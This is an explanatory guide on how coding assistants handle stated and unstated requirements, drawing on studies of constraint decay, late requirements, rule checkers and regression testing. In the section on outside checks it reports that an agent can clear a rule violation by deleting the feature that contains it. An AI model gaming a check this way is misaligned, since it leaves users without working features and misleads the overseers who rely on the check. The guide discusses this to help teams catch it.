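A model can miss requirements when given too many at once. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, models met them 98.7% of the time. When they stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, so about three or four of the 19 went unmet. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models met others less often for no obvious reason. For instance, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

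In the main experiment, prompts that omitted a requirement usually did worse than prompts that stated it, with success 22.6% lower on average. An important requirement is therefore worth stating even in a long prompt, but stating one that the model already meets by default lengthens the prompt with little benefit.

Yang and colleagues tested this idea with an automatic search for the best subset of requirements to state. It raised average success by 3.8% on the three original tasks and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. On a website-building prompt shared by users of the coding tool Cursor, the search cut the length from 431 tokens to 121 and raised the share of requirements met from 44.1% to 47.4%. A second method rewrote the prompt using feedback on each requirement, mostly by merging and reordering them. The resulting prompt was longer, at 654 tokens, but met 53.5% of the requirements,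 so a prompt's content and organisation evidently matter more than its length.

These experiments used old models, and most did not involve writing code. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, studied coding agents with somewhat newer ones. The agents had to build the server side of a blogging site. The site's behaviour was always the same, but the prompt placed more and more restrictions on how to build it. The table shows the share of 291 checks of the site's behaviour that three of the combinations passed:

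| Restrictions in the prompt | OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent with Kimi-K2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web framework only | 95.6% | 85.4% | 78.2% |
| Also four separate layers of code | 97.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| Also a PostgreSQL database | 87.3% | 62.9% | 27.1% |
| Also a set library for database access | 78.6% | 53.7% | 48.0% |

The eight strongest combinations lost an average of 30 percentage points between the first level and the last. Dente and colleagues call this constraint decay, but the number of instructions may not be the main cause. Requiring a particular database reduced performance by 14 to 19 points, and requiring separate layers reduced it by 9. Requiring a library for database access also added an instruction, but reduced performance by less than 2 points. That requirement may have helped GPT-5.2 by making clear how the code should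 use the database.

A program that stores its data in a database is harder to write than one that keeps everything in memory. The agents also mostly obeyed the restrictions. When the researchers stopped penalising violations, the average loss fell only from 30 points to 28. If the software needs a database, leaving that out of the prompt won't make the work easier. In another 20 tasks, agents added features to existing projects that already had the layers, the database and the library. No combination completed more than 55% of these tasks, even though the agents could read the restrictions from the code.

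### When the assistant ignores what it was told

Generated code misses some stated requirements because they conflict with the model's usual approach. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six technical constraints each. The code met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints but 90.5% of those Tang expected to conflict with the models' usual approach.

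Most of the 47 failures came from two web design tasks. In one, the prompt required CSS Modules, which keep the styling in separate files, but the model broke this rule in 17 of 21 runs, usually by writing the styles inline. Five of these failures arguably resulted from a conflict in the prompt, which also required everything to be in a single file.

Tang worded the constraints as full sentences, short phrases and coded tags, and average compliance stayed between 96.3% and 97.2%. If an assistant keeps breaking a rule that the prompt already states clearly, rephrasing it is unlikely to help much.

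In a follow-up, Tang tested eight other prohibitions. The model obeyed seven of them in every run and broke the eighth in all nine. That prohibition was on `urllib`, Python's standard library for working with web addresses. The model wrote its own code to send requests but still used `urllib.parse` to split up the addresses. It may have taken the ban to cover only sending requests. A short check catches the usual ways of importing the library:

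```python
banned = re.compile(r"^\s*(import|from)\s+urllib\b", re.M)

def test_no_urllib():
    for path in Path("src").rglob("*.py"):
        assert not banned.search(path.read_text()), path
```

A model is a less dependable checker. When Tang had one review the finished code, it missed a violation 29 times and reported a nonexistent one 11 times. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that coding agents were right only 53% of the time when asked whether an implementation was correct. The newest agents in Sun and colleagues' security study were better at spotting flaws in their own code, but all the code in that test was vulnerable, so an agent that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

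Uncaught mistakes also affect later work. Gupta gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agents completed an average of 95% of requests when handling them separately, but 51% in sequence. The latter figure rose to 59% when agents learned from an outside check that their work was wrong and had one chance to repair it.

Outside checks cost extra, because the agent has to go back and fix what they find. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested a rule checker on code changes that contained violations. *Fixed or Deleted?* reports these costs per change:

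| Model | Without the checker | With the checker | Runs that needed a second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.18 | $0.42 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.06 | $0.17 | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.91 | $1.73 | 14% |

When given the checker's findings, Sonnet 5.5 repaired the violation in 90% of runs and left code that still compiled. This cost less than a fifth as much as running Fable 5.1 without a checker. An extra check for deletions accounted for 13% to 42% of the added cost. An agent can remove a violation by deleting the feature that contains it, so a team should always run the tests for the stated requirements alongside the rule check.

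### Requirements that arrive after coding has begun

People often think of a requirement only after the assistant has started work. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues studied 3,553 sessions between developers and coding agents from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of records that developers agreed to share. According to a summary of the study, *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), developers added a requirement after the agent had started editing in about a fifth of sessions.

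In the five edits after a new requirement, the agent deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of its own code, compared with 29.4 after comparable edits without a new requirement. The ratio is 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). Of the deleted or replaced lines, 74% had survived at least three earlier edits.

Nearly half of the late requirements narrowed what the agent was allowed to do, and about a third added something. The researchers attributed 82.1% of them to the user's preferences and only 16.0% to something the user had noticed in the unfinished software. People may not know what they prefer until they have a version to react to, so these figures don't establish the summary's conclusion that users could nearly always have stated these requirements at the start.

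*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a feature that, on the third day of building a grading system, matched its specification exactly but did not meet the actual need. This became clear only when people used it. The paper therefore recommends settling some requirements in advance, such as legal rules and the structure of the data, and using a running version to discover others.

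The ratio of 1.96 may also be too high, because the method sometimes counted moved or reformatted lines as deleted. Matching the edits more strictly lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval that just included 1.

Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 25 tasks and two agents, in which they stated one constraint either at the start or in a second round. Agents that received it late changed 9.3 lines in the second round, compared with 0.1 for those that already had it, but the latter had done the extra work in the first round. Over both rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol changed 4.4 fewer lines when the constraint came late. The final code passed 95.0% of tests when the constraint came first and 92.9% when it came second. A late requirement therefore does little harm in a small task, but it is likely to do more when it affects a design that much of the code depends on.

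The summary suggests blocking all edits until someone has written down the constraints. Its sample check looks for the marker `[C]` in `AGENTS.md`. But the sample instructions for that file already contain the marker, in a list of what each task should include, so the check would never block anything. A team should break each rule once on purpose to confirm that its check works.

Someone should record each requirement outside the conversation when it arrives. Agents that take over a project need a good record, though it is far from enough for them to succeed. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) had agents take over projects from the history of earlier conversations. None of the six agent setups worked out a fully correct set of current requirements, and on average they delivered everything requested in only 4.95% of cases. Supplying the correct requirements raised this only to 8.11%, so most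 of the difficulty lay in the coding.

### Choosing a response

The two success rates from the earlier tests give a rough estimate of what each response is worth. As before, s is the rate when the prompt omits the requirement, and c is the rate when the prompt states it. If one miss costs H hours, then:

average cost if omitted = (1 − s) × H

average saving from stating it = (c − s) × H

Suppose that letting one customer open another's invoices would create 100 hours of work for the shop. With s at 63% and c at 95%, leaving the ownership requirement out of the prompt leads to an average of 37 hours of work per feature, and stating it reduces this to 5. An automatic check that catches nine in ten of the remaining failures reduces it to half an hour. A wrong column heading that takes two minutes to fix adds at most two minutes per feature on average, even if it happens every time.

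When a failure could cause serious harm, the team should use the highest failure rate consistent with its results, not the observed rate. The assistant never changed stored data in 20 runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. If a miss would take 100 hours to fix, the expected loss is up to 14 hours per feature, which easily justifies a test.

| Test result | Little harm | Serious harm |
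|---|---|---|
| The assistant nearly always infers the requirement | Leave it out of the prompt | Add an automatic check, and state it unless many clean runs support leaving it out |
| The assistant often misses it but meets it when told | State it if fixing the misses takes longer | State it and add an automatic check |
| The assistant often misses it even when told | Accept the risk or fix the code by hand | Block failing changes and have a person write or review that part |
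| Only the requester knows it | Let the assistant choose and say what it chose | Make the assistant ask before it writes the code |

For the invoice page, ownership belongs in the second row and under serious harm, and names in different alphabets belong in the third row. If a wrong name would make an invoice legally invalid, a developer should choose the font and add a test with names in several alphabets. When nobody can list the specific risks, which is common with security, a general reminder takes little effort to add but prevents only some of the failures.

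### Keeping the tests and running them again

A requirement still needs its test even if the assistant currently infers it. A model update can change default behaviour without warning, and compliance with unstated requirements drops more often after updates than compliance with stated ones. Yang and colleagues recommend checking every known requirement, stated or not, for each new prompt or model.

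The team needs an ordinary test in the project that runs on every change and stops bad code from reaching users. It also needs to measure the assistant by giving it a shortened prompt and running a hidden test on the code it writes. If the team copies the hidden test into the project, the assistant can read it, so passing it no longer shows that the assistant inferred the requirement. The team can then measure the same requirement on another feature. For example, once the ownership test for invoices is in the project, a hidden test can check whether a user can open someone else's delivery address.

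| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The model, even to a minor new version | All hidden tests, with shortened and complete prompts |
| The instruction file or standard prompt | All hidden tests, with shortened and complete prompts |
| The agent program, its tools or its settings | All hidden tests, with shortened and complete prompts |
| The project's code or documents | Tests of requirements recorded there |
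| Nothing that the team knows of | A small sample every month, in case the provider has changed the model |

Adding a line to the instruction file requires a full rerun of the tests because requirements can interfere with one another. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) describes a patch to Iroha, a blockchain program, that had to combine sets of signatures and keep separate states isolated. The update that combined the signatures broke the isolation. A test of only the newly added requirement would have passed.

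Teams that add requirements during long conversations should also test the assistant that way. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives agents the same requirements either all at once or step by step, then runs the same final checks. A team can use this design to find out whether later requirements make the assistant violate earlier ones.

A few runs are enough to detect a large drop in the success rate, but not a small one. The table shows how likely it is that every run still passes after the rate has fallen, so that the team notices nothing:

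| Success rate after the change | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Ten runs per requirement are a reasonable start. But if a team tracks 50 requirements and the assistant meets each in 98% of runs, about nine will fail at least once in ten runs by chance. The team should therefore run the failed tests about 20 more times before it changes anything. Where a miss would do serious harm, it should use more runs from the start.

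Retesting can also show which instructions the assistant no longer needs. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) studied how maintainers revise instruction files for agents. For each instruction that a maintainer had added or deleted, the researchers wrote a request that depended on it and a simple text check for whether the answer complied. They then compared answers from 21 models given the old file, the new file, or only the file's name and description. A team can do the same with each line of its own file. If deleting a line changes nothing over many runs and missing the requirement would do little harm, the team can remove the line, but it should keep the test in case the next model needs the instruction.

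The team can monitor the risks it has accepted by counting how often developers have to correct the assistant. *SWE-chat* distinguishes corrections, in which the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information, from rejections and from reports that the code is broken. Of the three, corrections are the most likely to reveal an unstated requirement. If developers keep making the same correction, the team underestimated either how often the assistant would miss the requirement or how much time each miss would take up, and it should choose again from the decision table.
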